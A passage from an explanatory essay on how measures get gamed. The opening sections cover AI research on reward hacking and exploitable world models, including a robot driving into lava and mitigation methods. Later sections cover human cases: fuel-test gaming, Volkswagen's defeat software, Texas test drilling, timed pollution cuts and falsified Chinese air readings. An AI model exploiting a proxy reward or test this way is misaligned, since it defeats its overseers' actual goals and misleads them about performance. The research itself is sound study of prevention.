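These scores come from the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could pick because they knew the true score. Someone with only the proxy could not do this, although the penalty on situations worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. Estimating r also requires somebody to observe the goal at least some of the time. In the language-model task, the "goal" was itself only a larger learned estimate, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a program could hack that too if it was optimized hard enough.

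The definition also makes hacking depend on the baseline. If self-driving cars blocked one ramp for ten minutes a day but improved traffic enough elsewhere to reduce total commuting time, the definition would not count this as hacking the proxy, though people who use that ramp might disagree.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the need for a new definition by saying that Skalse and colleagues found a proxy to be unhackable only if it is equivalent to the goal up to scaling. This summary omits that the finding depends on the set of policies and does not apply to short lists of them. The two approaches are closer than the summary suggests, since in both the verdict depends on which behaviour is considered.

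Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a proxy can correlate with the goal and still diverge from it without limit in situations the base policy never reaches. A program under strong pressure to score well may reach those situations. The researchers therefore train a program to do as well as possible under whichever goal is worst for it, among those with the required correlation with the proxy. This program did better in the worst case than one trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The new method is cautious in much the same way as the robot in Lavaland, but it relies on a correlation instead of an inference about the designer.

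### The right goal and the wrong map

An ambulance driver rightly wants to reach the hospital quickly. The map shows a 20-minute route over a bridge and a 30-minute route on the ring road. The bridge has closed since the map was drawn, so the first route now takes 50 minutes. The driver follows the map, chooses the first route and arrives late.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this kind of failure model exploitation. A model here is a picture of the environment, meaning the chance that each action leads from one situation to another. The reward stays the same. The real environment and the model are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

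J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π) < J_model(π′).

This is the definition of hackability with two environments in place of two rewards. Lucas's official, who misjudges how households will respond to a rebate, may be making this kind of mistake.

The main result, like the earlier one, is that a model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, apart from the same trivial and equivalent cases. The reassuring result about short lists of policies does not carry over. Its proof negates a reward, but a model can't be negated because probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. On some short lists, every possible environment ranks the policies the same way, so no interesting safe model exists.

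Small errors are less dangerous if the planner looks only a short way ahead. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the most by which the model can be wrong about the probability of any set of next situations. A serious disagreement is one in which reality and the model rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Such disagreements are impossible if the effective number of steps ahead is no more than

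((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

With ε = 1, the worst-case guarantee covers 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. The planner needs a model a hundred times as accurate to look about nine times as far ahead, though many models will do better than the guarantee.

Every case of model exploitation can be restated as a case of reward hacking by defining a new reward. For each action in each situation, the new reward is how often the worse policy takes that action in the real environment minus how often the better policy does. In the ambulance example, the driver would get 1 for taking the bridge and −1 for taking the ring road. A driver with a perfect map and this reward would make the same mistake as the driver with the old map. The method always works because the worse policy beats the better one on the new reward by the sum of the squared differences, which here is 1² +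 1² = 2.

The reverse is not always possible. Suppose a workshop owner wants mechanics to do repairs but pays them only for inspections, and neither kind of work affects what they can do next. A mechanic who only inspects earns more than one who only repairs, although the owner would prefer the second. A false belief about the workshop could not produce this reversal, because someone who values only repairs would rank the mechanic who does them higher in any environment.

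A wrong model is not just a special case of a wrong reward. Nobody gave the ambulance driver a reward for using the bridge. Someone who already knows about the mistake can construct such a reward afterwards, but it reproduces only that one comparison and need not match the driver's other choices.

The restatement is also a poor guide to choosing a fix. The hospital could compensate for the old map by fining drivers who use the bridge, and in the short run this would work as well as a new map. But once the bridge reopened, drivers would still take the slower route to avoid the fine. A correct map with the original goal would keep working, as long as someone updated it.

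The restatement is possible because a policy's score combines the rewards with how often the policy earns each of them. Someone who sees only the final ranking can't tell whether the rewards or the frequencies were wrong. The lava case fits both descriptions, because Alice's reward has no penalty for lava and she didn't picture lava in the places where the robot would go. She would probably have added the penalty if she had been asked about lava, which suggests the fault was in her picture. But even with a perfect map, the robot would have driven into the lava, because it was guided only by a reward that didn't penalize doing so.

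### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

For roughly a decade before 2007, European car buyers relied on fuel ratings from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on rollers while instruments captured the exhaust. The ratings appeared on labels and in advertisements, but no European policy depended directly on them.

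In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, measured with the same test. No manufacturer met the limit at the time. If manufacturers had kept the same range of cars, they would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per car. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to emissions ratings.

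Manufacturers had many ways to game the test. They paid the firms that carried it out, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to submit a modified car. They could remove optional equipment to save weight, take off the side mirrors, tape over the seams in the bodywork and overinflate the tyres. They could also tune the engine to run especially well at the speeds used in the test.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with fuel use on Dutch roads. Their data came from a company that supplies fuel cards, mostly to drivers of employer-provided cars. At each fill-up, the company recorded the litres bought and the driver entered the odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers.

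Cars released around 1998 used about 12 per cent more fuel on the road than in the official test, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55 per cent more. The official figure fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4, but consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 between 2008 and 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

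The gap grew just as the policy came in. Had it stayed at 12 per cent, it would have done little harm, because anyone could have added 12 per cent to the rating. The researchers checked whether changes in the mix of models, the age of the cars, the season or the distance driven could explain the increase. Accounting for these factors changed the estimated increase, but it remained large. It also appeared at every major manufacturer. If people had started driving more carelessly because fuel-efficient cars are cheap to run, the gap should have been larger and grown faster for diesels, but this did not happen.

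This is good evidence, though not from an experiment. All the manufacturers came under pressure at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. People whose employers pay for fuel may also drive differently from other drivers, which would distort the size of the gap in any one year more than its growth.

The gap varied about as much between models at the end of the period as at the start, so a buyer in 2014 may still have been able to use the label to rank two new cars roughly correctly. But a government would have badly overestimated its progress if it had compared new cars in 2014 with those of 2006.

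### Who gained

Reynaert and Sallee argue that car buyers, as buyers, probably gained from the false ratings. False ratings harm buyers by leading some of them to choose the wrong car, or to buy a car when they would otherwise have done without. Someone who would have bought the same car at the same price anyway isn't harmed in this way, though their fuel bills may be higher than they expected. But false ratings also affect prices.

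Without a policy, gaming the test further harms buyers by raising prices, because a manufacturer can charge more for a car that seems cheap to run. Under a strict policy, gaming lowers prices instead. A manufacturer that complies honestly must fit expensive technology or change its prices to steer people towards smaller cars. One that games the test avoids much of that cost and passes some of the saving on to buyers.

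To compare these effects, Reynaert and Sallee estimated buyers' preferences from car sales in seven European countries and simulated the Dutch market of 2007. In the simulation, every manufacturer had to cut the average emissions of the cars it sold by 5 per cent. When manufacturers complied honestly by changing their prices, the median price rose by 1,860 euros. When manufacturers could game the test, buyers were better off, even if they fully believed the false ratings. They gained about ten times as much from lower prices as they lost from mistaken choices.

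This conclusion leaves out the pollution that the policy was meant to prevent. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing reductions at $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014, assuming that each ton of carbon does $40 of damage. Gaming could even increase total emissions. If manufacturers comply only by gaming and buyers believe the ratings, cars will seem cheaper to run and more people will buy them.

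The result for buyers also assumes that honest compliance is costly to them. Some engineering estimates imply that the necessary technology would save drivers more in fuel than it adds to the price. If so, buyers would have gained from honest compliance and lost that gain because of gaming. Because the simulation sets the amount of gaming in advance, it cannot show how much gaming a stricter or looser policy would cause.

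The practice strengthened the pressure on manufacturers. In the simulation, the policy roughly tripled the gain to a single manufacturer that gamed the test while all its rivals were honest, so staying honest would have been expensive.

### Testing on the road

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test and much less well on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Taping a car's seams for a test changes only some details of the car. Volkswagen's software defeated the purpose of laboratory testing, which is useful only if a car works there as it does elsewhere.

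In 2017, the European Union began to replace the old laboratory cycle with a longer and more demanding one. It also began to require new models to pass a test on public roads, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. Traffic, hills and weather vary from one drive to the next, so engineers can no longer tune the pollution controls to a single known series of speeds. But the road test limits only nitrogen oxides and fine particles. A car's official fuel rating still comes from the laboratory, so the road test does not directly close the gap that Reynaert and Sallee measured.

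## Who keeps the record and what depends on it

Reynaert and Sallee could detect the false fuel ratings because a fuel-card company had kept a separate record of how much fuel the cars used, which no manufacturer could influence. Other researchers have also checked metrics by comparing them with a reading that carries no rewards or penalties. In the most useful cases, the measure stays roughly the same while one part of the setting changes, such as what depends on the number, when the measurement happens, or who reports it.

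### A test with stakes and a test without

During the 1990s, pupils in Texas made such large gains on the state's own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school. The scores also counted in evaluations of teachers and principals, and in some cases affected their pay.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to samples of pupils in most American states. Schools have little reason to prepare for NAEP because it produces no scores for individual pupils, schools or districts.

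The two tests use different scales, so the researchers divided each change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations takes the average pupil to a level that 31 per cent of pupils had reached before.

Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texas fourth-graders rose on NAEP by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for the rest, but on TAAS by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP over four years, well above the national increase, but they gained much more on TAAS over a similar period. In eighth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gains were only slightly above the national ones, while TAAS scores again rose steeply.

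The tests also differed on the gap between white and black pupils, which widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on TAAS. By 1998, the gap on TAAS was about half as large as on NAEP, where it was one standard deviation in fourth-grade reading.

Klein and colleagues do not claim to know why the results differed, but they think it plausible that schools spent a great deal of class time preparing pupils for TAAS in particular. Texas published the questions after each sitting, and the next year's questions looked much the same. If schools with many poor and minority pupils did the most drilling, that would also explain why the gap narrowed only on TAAS. The gap may also have narrowed because TAAS was too easy for some of the most able pupils, who had no room left to improve. But that would have reduced the average gains on TAAS, so it cannot explain why they were so large.

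*RAND versus RAND*, a review of the study in Education Next, reasonably objects that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a general one. If Texas schools began to teach fractions better, and TAAS had more questions on fractions than NAEP, TAAS scores would rise faster without any gaming.

Jacob (2007) examined this possibility in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, using data on individual questions. Differences in the skills tested and question format explained the faster improvement on TAAS among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders. The objection therefore seems to hold for the younger pupils. Even for them, teaching may have narrowed, since a school can improve on the skills a test covers by neglecting others.

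The tests also differ in how hard pupils try. Pupils may not try very hard on NAEP, but Klein and colleagues point out that this should be about equally true every year, so it should not distort the gains. It is less clear that effort on TAAS stayed constant. If pupils took it more seriously as the stakes became familiar, some of the TAAS gain would reflect effort rather than learning or drilling.

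The tests differed in who gave them as well as in their stakes. Teachers gave TAAS to their own classes, while trained administrators from outside the classroom gave NAEP, so a teacher who wanted to help pupils cheat could have done so more easily on TAAS. Comparing the scores cannot separate cheating from drilling, because both would raise TAAS scores without changing NAEP scores.

### The dispute about twenty schools

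Klein and colleagues had become curious about TAAS because of an odd result in a smaller study. In the spring of 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS, and a few weeks later the researchers gave them three other tests. On one of these, a mathematics test from the commercial Stanford 9 series, pupils wrote out their own answers.

The correlation between the two mathematics tests was 0.46 among individual pupils, which is a little low, but only 0.02 among the schools' average scores. Averages normally agree better than individual scores do, because the pupils' lucky and unlucky errors cancel out. The averages on the researchers' own three tests did agree, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88.

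To see how drilling could have this effect, suppose the pupils of three schools would average 40, 50 and 60 without it. The weaker schools drill harder, so drilling adds 20, 10 and 0 marks respectively. All three schools now average 60, and you can't tell from the averages which school's pupils know more. Within each school, the abler pupils still get higher marks, so the correlation among pupils remains.

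Schools with more poor pupils normally have lower average scores, but among the 20 schools the correlation between poverty and TAAS mathematics scores was slightly positive, at 0.13. Toenjes (2005), in *What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?*, repeated the calculation for 225,433 pupils at 2,825 Texas schools and found the usual pattern, with a correlation of −0.55. He concluded that the 20 schools were highly unrepresentative.

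In *Response to "What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?"* (2005), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues reply that they never meant to describe the whole state from 20 schools. They wanted to know whether two tests agreed about the same schools, and their comparison of TAAS with NAEP did not use those schools. Both points are right. Toenjes shows that the strange relationship with poverty was not general, but he did not have a second test for his 2,825 schools, and he says that one would be needed to settle whether the disagreement between tests was general too.

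Chance alone is not a good explanation for the result, although Education Next dismisses it because the sample was so small. If the researchers had picked the 20 schools at random, a correlation of 0.02 would suggest a true value between about −0.43 and 0.46, still well below 0.71. But they did not pick them at random, and all 20 were in one part of Texas, so the disagreement between the tests could be real but specific to that area.

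Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein worked, had praised Texas for its progress on NAEP. Led by David Grissmer, the team used seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996 and adjusted for pupils' backgrounds. Education Next treats the two studies as contradictory and both as unsound. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked a different question, whether the TAAS gains were believable. Texas could have improved faster than other states and still have exaggerated its improvement several times over. The studies seem to disagree about how remarkable the NAEP gains were, but the case against TAAS doesn't depend on that.

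### Cleaner air every sixth day

US air-pollution rules allow a clearer comparison because the same monitor in the same place is sometimes on and sometimes off. Counties must keep the concentration of fine particles below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter rules, and if it keeps failing, the area can lose federal approval for highway projects.

Many monitoring sites operate only every sixth day, since staff have to collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. According to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures, a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it operates daily. The EPA publishes the following year's calendar, so everybody knows in advance which days will count.

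*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses 13 years of satellite readings around 1,193 sites in 563 counties to examine what happened on the other days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air scatter or absorb.

Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. It was roughly level across the five unmonitored days and fell sharply on the sixth, when the monitors ran. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for this. The weather has no six-day cycle, and the working week doesn't explain the pattern either, because in any 42 days the monitors run exactly once on each day of the week.

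Zou also looked for the same pattern at sites where nobody had a reason to produce it. Some of these sites operate every day. Over 800 others measure hazardous pollutants, mostly on the six-day calendar, but no legal limit applies to their readings.

| | Readings count towards a legal limit | No legal limit applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors operate every sixth day | Air 1.6 per cent dirtier on the other days | No detectable gap |
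| Monitors operate every day | No detectable gap | Not examined |

A gap appeared only where the readings had consequences under a legal limit and the schedule left some days without readings.

Zou also studied 490 monitoring sites that closed. The monitoring calendar continued after a site closed, so Zou could still compare the days when it would have operated with the days when it would not. The gap in pollution was about 2.1 per cent while the sites were open. It disappeared after they closed, mainly because the formerly monitored days became dirtier, while the other days changed little.

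This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days and not making up for it later. If so, the response did a little good, since the air was cleaner on one day in six. The harm lay in the impression it gave. Suppose a county's air contains 15.2 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on unmonitored days and 1.6 per cent less on monitored ones. Its official average is 14.96, just under the limit of 15 that applied at the time, but the true average is 15.16. (The example assumes that the satellite's percentage also holds at ground level. It may not, because the satellite sees the whole column of air at one moment, while a monitor usually averages a full day on the ground.)

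The gap averaged 1.6 per cent but varied considerably. It was more than 7 per cent when a county's fine-particle reading in the previous month had been above 15, and disappeared when the reading had been far below the limit. People seem to have made the effort when it was most likely to matter.

It is less clear who they were. Zou doubts that factories could have organised this among themselves, partly because they do not usually see last month's readings in time. Local governments do see them, and can declare an "Action Day" to ask the public to drive less and save energy. Across 346 cities and other areas, these warnings were about 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitored day. But that is only about 100 of 6,232 warnings over ten years, which seems too few to explain much of the gap.

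Industry probably mattered as well, since counties with a large wood-products industry were more likely to have big gaps. Wood plants pollute heavily and run at only about 60 per cent of capacity, so they can move work from one day to another. Doing so would be expensive for a coal-fired power station, which usually runs around the clock. This correlation across counties doesn't prove that the wood plants caused the gaps, but it fits the idea that a metric is easier to game when people have more freedom of action.

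Monitoring more often might help. At sites that operated every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and could have been due to chance, though Zou found a response at those far from any daily monitor. A random schedule is the obvious alternative, but the filters need so much manual work that somebody would have to know the dates in advance. If local governments knew the dates, they might reveal them to local polluters.

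### The power to leave cases out

A published timetable leaves out five days in six for everyone. In other systems, the people being judged have some say in which cases to leave out, so they can improve an average without changing any reading in it.

If pupils' scores follow a bell curve and a school exempts the lowest-scoring 10 per cent from a test, the average score rises by 0.20 standard deviations, even though nobody has learned anything. That increase is larger than the gain Texas fourth-graders made in reading on NAEP in four years. Exempting only the lowest 5 per cent would raise the average by 0.11 standard deviations.

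*Accountability Texas-style* (2012) reports that schools in one large urban district in Texas did something like this. Low-achieving elementary pupils were especially likely to be left out of the TAAS results, either through exemptions for special education or language or because their scores were missing. The gains on TAAS did not show up on the Stanford 9, which carried low stakes in that district. The researchers concluded from the figures and interviews that the rewards and punishments had given schools a reason to keep some pupils out of testing, and eventually out of school.

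The exemptions alone would not prove this. Pupils who are still learning English will probably do badly on a reading test, so even a scrupulous school will exempt more low scorers than high scorers. The mismatch with the Stanford 9 is better evidence that the TAAS gains did not reflect real learning, but drilling could also have caused it. Isolating the effect of the power to exempt would require comparing similar schools with the same test and the same stakes, only some of which could decide who took the test.

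Exclusions can also affect a test meant to serve as a check. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities while the country as a whole was excluding fewer, and that more Texas pupils were dropping out or repeating a year. They therefore suspect that even the modest NAEP gains in Texas were somewhat too high.

Something similar can happen with air pollution, because local governments operate monitors whose readings count against them. If a monitor is not running on a high-pollution day, that day is left out of the average. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to shut down when the local government had issued an air-quality alert based on its own forecast. They found clusters of monitors with suspiciously timed shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

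That is a small part of a large country, and some of it could have innocent causes. Hot weather, for example, might both worsen pollution and break equipment. But the method makes good use of the alerts, because they show what officials expected before they knew what the monitor would record.

### Cities that reported their own pollution

Chinese cities had a more direct way to improve their air-quality figures. The central government set targets for local officials and considered the results in promotions, but the officials' own environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. A bureau could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number.

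Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, had already found signs of this in figures for 2001 to 2010. Cities wanted as many "blue-sky days" as possible, meaning days with pollution below a fixed cut-off. About half the cities reported particle levels with a suspicious break at the cut-off. This test is good at detecting officials who lower a figure to just under the cut-off, but it can't show how much they have lowered all the other figures.

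The government then automated the monitoring. Stations began sending their readings straight to the central government, which could compare neighbouring stations and investigate discrepancies. The public could see the figures every hour. Cities kept the same instruments and method for measuring PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres across). Most of the new equipment was for pollutants the stations had not measured before.

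*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares pollution readings from shortly before and shortly after each city automated its monitoring, at 654 stations in 123 cities. Automating the stations would not make the actual level of pollution jump that day, so a jump in the readings would point to a change in the reporting. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

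Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35 per cent of the average level after automation. Satellite readings did not jump. American consulates' own monitors for finer particles in five Chinese cities showed no significant change either.

Cities could choose to automate before their deadline, and a city with something to hide might have picked a time of year when pollution was about to fall. Greenstone and colleagues therefore looked separately at 84 cities that waited for the deadline. The jump in those cities was larger, at 57 micrograms, perhaps because the cities with the least to hide had automated first.

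Another difficulty is that the main deadlines fell on 1 January, in the most polluted season. The researchers adjusted for the month and the weather. They also compared cities that automated at the start of 2013 with cities that automated a year later. Over the following year, reported PM10 in the first group was roughly 24 to 32 per cent higher than this comparison would predict. Both groups went through winter, so a normal seasonal rise cannot explain the difference.

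Automation also brought stricter rules about missing data. A station now needed at least 20 hours of readings to report a daily figure, up from 12, and 324 days to report a yearly one, up from 60. Officials therefore lost some of their power to leave data out when they lost control of the readings. Greenstone and colleagues found that the stricter rules could not have produced the jump mechanically.

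The same bureaus had also reported nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide, but PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so lowering the other two figures would seldom have helped. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and the change in sulphur dioxide was not statistically significant. Officials could have falsified all three figures, but they seem to have concentrated on PM10.

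Of the 74 cities for which the researchers could make separate estimates, 33 had a statistically significant increase, according to *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. The average increase per city was 28.2 micrograms. Increases tended to be larger in poorer cities and in cities where the air had actually been more polluted. A measure of local corruption did not clearly predict larger increases, which suggests that temptation mattered more than the officials' character, though a correlation across 74 cities cannot establish this.

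False figures also misled residents who wanted to protect themselves. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent. People may have learned that the air was dirtier than they thought, or they may only have noticed the publicity about the new system.

### After somebody else takes over

Automation closed off one way to improve the figures, but officials still had a reason to look for others. The central government judged a city by the average of its monitoring stations, which cover only some places. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that used satellite data to estimate how much pollution fell after automation at different distances from a monitor. The drop was largest close to the monitor and shrank steadily until it approached zero beyond about 120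 kilometres.

Cleaning the air near the monitors is better than falsifying the readings, because people who live there breathe cleaner air. It also isn't necessarily gaming, since an honest official would start in the same places if most monitors were in crowded cities. But the stations' average will still overstate the improvement for people who live further away.

An outside operator may also come to depend on the people it is supposed to watch. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines a reform in which the Chinese authorities assigned firms to run the monitoring stations. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' characteristics, and no firm operated stations in its home city. The reform appears to have led officials who were still eligible for promotion, but not those aged 58 or over, to direct city contracts to the firm assigned to their city. Pollution fell noticeably around the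 time a city signed one of these contracts.

A contract might have paid for work that made the air cleaner, so the fall alone does not prove that a firm understated its readings. The difference between younger and older officials is harder to explain innocently, because a city's need for equipment or services should not depend on whether its officials can still hope for promotion.

Control of the record can matter even when the evidence stays on paper for anyone to check. For years, teachers in New York marked the state's high-school exit examinations in their own schools. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) estimates that teachers inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near an important pass mark. A series of reforms ended the practice.

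The teachers may have inflated scores to help their pupils rather than the school's record. An inflated score that put a pupil just above a cut-off raised the chance of graduating by 27 per cent, so a kind teacher might well have looked for one more mark. Whatever the motive, scores near the cut-off became a less accurate measure of how pupils had done in the examination.

### Comparing a measure before and after rewards

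These studies mostly test whether a number rose by more than it should have. An employer or a school can also ask whether the number can still be used to distinguish good performers from bad ones once it carries a reward. If someone recorded both the measure and the goal before the reward existed and records them again afterwards, the employer or school can compare how the two were related in each period.

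Suppose a school occasionally gives its pupils a long, careful examination with no consequences, and treats the result as what they really know. In the example of the surprise test, a mark was the sum of knowledge, G, and luck, N. Drilling adds a third part, D. If the three are independent, the average difference in knowledge between two pupils whose marks differ by 1 is

slope = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(D) + Var(N)).

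Before the school attaches any reward to the marks, nobody drills. If Var(G) is 1 and Var(N) is 0.25, the slope is 0.8. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen once the school attaches a reward.

| After the school rewards high marks | Slope | Average marks gained from drilling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers drill by different amounts, and Var(D) is 1 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Every teacher drills equally | 0.80 | 2 |
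| Nobody drills, but weaker pupils catch up and Var(G) falls to 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the first case the slope falls because a high mark may now reflect a teacher who drills hard. An employer in a model like Baker's would then reduce the bonus. In the second case every mark is too high by 2, but the differences between pupils are as informative as before, so the slope does not reflect the problem at all. The European fuel ratings were closer to the second case, since the gap grew at every major manufacturer while the spread between models hardly changed.

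In the third case, the reward has worked as intended, and the slope falls only because the pupils have become more alike. Someone who looked only at the slope might abolish a successful scheme.

It therefore helps to check the averages as well as the slope. Comparing averages, as with TAAS and NAEP, can detect drilling that affects everybody equally, while comparing slopes can detect drilling that is heavier in some classrooms than in others. To rule out the false alarm, the school should also check whether the spread of G has changed, which it can do from the long examination alone.

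This comparison requires records of both the rewarded measure and the separate measure of the goal from before the reward began. An organisation often starts collecting a measure only when it starts paying for it, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. People must also have no reason to game the separate measure. If teachers learned that the long examination would decide whether they kept their bonuses, they would have a reason to drill for that too.

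### What the comparisons can separate

The field studies come close to changing one part of the setting at a time, but none of them quite manages it.

| Comparison | Part of the setting that changed | What it cannot separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas's own test and the national one | What depended on the score | Stakes from the content of the test, the predictability of its questions and who gave it |
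| Pupils included in and missing from the Texas test | Who could leave a case out | Strategic exemptions from justified ones, and exclusion from drilling |
| Monitored and unmonitored days in American counties | When somebody took a reading | The response of local governments from that of factories |
| Chinese cities before and after automation | Who controlled the readings | Central checks from public scrutiny, which began together |
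| New York examinations before and after the reforms | How easily teachers could change a score | The wish to help a pupil from the wish to help the school |

The stakes are the hardest part to isolate, because governments rarely attach them to one measure and not to an identical one. The American monitors without a legal limit allow a fairly close comparison, since most follow the same calendar as the regulated ones. But they record different pollutants and may stand in different kinds of places. In the Chinese figures, the same bureaus reported all three pollutants in the same cities, but PM10 differs from the two gases in more than its importance to the index.

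## The rules a measure leaves unwritten

The contractors in Texarkana could have taught their pupils the test answers even if an honest examiner had marked every paper and an independent office had kept the marks. The schools paid for higher scores and assumed that pupils would have to learn the subject to get them.

A condition like this, which a measure relies on but does not state, is an unwritten rule. A loophole is an action that fits the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives an example from England's National Health Service (NHS), where family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. In many areas, patients could then no longer book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. A voter told Tony Blair about this during the 2005 election campaign, apparently to his surprise. The restriction kept every booking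 within the target, but anyone who wanted to see a doctor the following week had to ring again nearer the time. The target relied on doctors continuing to take advance bookings, which presumably nobody had thought to require.

### Why conditions go unstated

Whoever wrote the 48-hour target probably did not foresee the response. Alice left lava out of her robot's reward for the same reason.

Other conditions are easy to foresee one at a time but too numerous to list. If the right decision depends on 20 yes-or-no circumstances, these can combine in more than a million ways. Leaving out the rare cases is often sensible. Suppose a rule has 100 gaps, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing £1,000 of damage while the rule is in force, and closing each gap takes a clause that costs £50 to draft. Drafting all the clauses would cost £5,000, while the expected damage without them is £1,000.

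This calculation assumes that problems occur by chance. People who gain from a gap can search the hundred gaps for the most profitable one and use it repeatedly, and ten uses would do £10,000 of damage. A definition that is complete enough for keeping statistics can therefore be too incomplete for deciding who gets paid.

People may also leave gaps on purpose. In 1998 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that if a court cannot verify some parts of a deal, it can be best to leave open other parts that a court could verify. Suppose a householder wants a builder to plaster two rooms. Careful work on the first room costs him £200 in extra time, and she can see the difference but couldn't prove it in court. He would make £300 on the second room. If the contract guarantees him both rooms, he gains £200 by skimping on the first. If it leaves the second room open, and he expects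 her to offer it only after good work, skimping saves him £200 but loses him the £300 he would make on the second room.

A head teacher can use vagueness in the same way. If she tells her staff that promotion depends partly on marks but gives no formula, she can discount marks she thinks came from drilling. The staff then have to trust her judgement, so some may prefer a formula.

### No vehicles in the park

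In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller published opposing essays, partly about how judges should read rules. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but less clearly bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by doubtful cases that a judge can't decide from their meaning alone.

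Fuller replied by imagining that some patriots want to mount a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet most people would hesitate to say that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that we need some idea of what a rule is for even when its words look clear.

On this point, gaming supports Fuller. The scores in Texarkana did go up, and a patient who books on Monday and sees a doctor on Tuesday has waited less than 48 hours. Both results fit the ordinary meaning of the words, but that meaning covers cases that the people who chose the words would have excluded.

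Hart's approach has a practical advantage, though, because clerks in more than a hundred hospitals have to record the same event in the same way. If each hospital decided for itself when waiting had begun for the target's purposes, nobody could compare the figures, and a hospital could choose an interpretation that improved its own. Metrics therefore need wording that people can apply without thinking much about its purpose, but such wording also leaves loopholes.

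Games also leave some rules unwritten, and players usually cope. In 1981 the philosopher Fred D'Agostino argued that a game consists of more than its official rules. It also has what he called an ethos, the conventions players and officials share about how to apply those rules in actual circumstances. The rules of basketball restrict physical contact, for instance, but players expect a certain amount and referees allow it, so someone who knew only the rule book would misjudge what counts as a foul.

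An ethos can protect a measure by ruling out actions that the written rules permit, but it can also undermine a measure by making it normal to break the rules. If everyone on a hospital ward rounds down a wait of six hours and four minutes, the practice may be as well established as contact is in basketball, and a new nurse will learn it as part of the job.

### Misunderstanding and evasion

Someone who breaks an unwritten rule may not know about it. Inverse reward design addresses this kind of failure by having a robot treat its reward as evidence of what the designer meant. A person who uses a loophole, however, usually understands the intention and chooses another reading of the rule because it suits them.

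The psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues have studied how this ability develops. Suppose a father tells his daughter not to eat any more biscuits, and she takes a slice of cake. A three-year-old may not have realised that he wanted her to save her appetite, but an eight-year-old probably knows what he meant and has noticed that he didn't say it. The researchers found from parents' reports that children start to use loopholes at around five or six. Children between four and ten expected a loophole to get a child into less trouble than outright disobedience, and they became better at inventing loopholes between five and ten.

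The researchers also found that adults reliably distinguish loopholes from both compliance and refusal. Adults expect people to use loopholes mainly when their own wishes conflict with those of the person giving the instruction and open refusal would have bad consequences for them. A manager who can neither easily meet a target nor safely reject it is in this position. However, the studies relied largely on parents' memories and on judgements about short stories, so they explain why loopholes are tempting but don't show how often employees use them.

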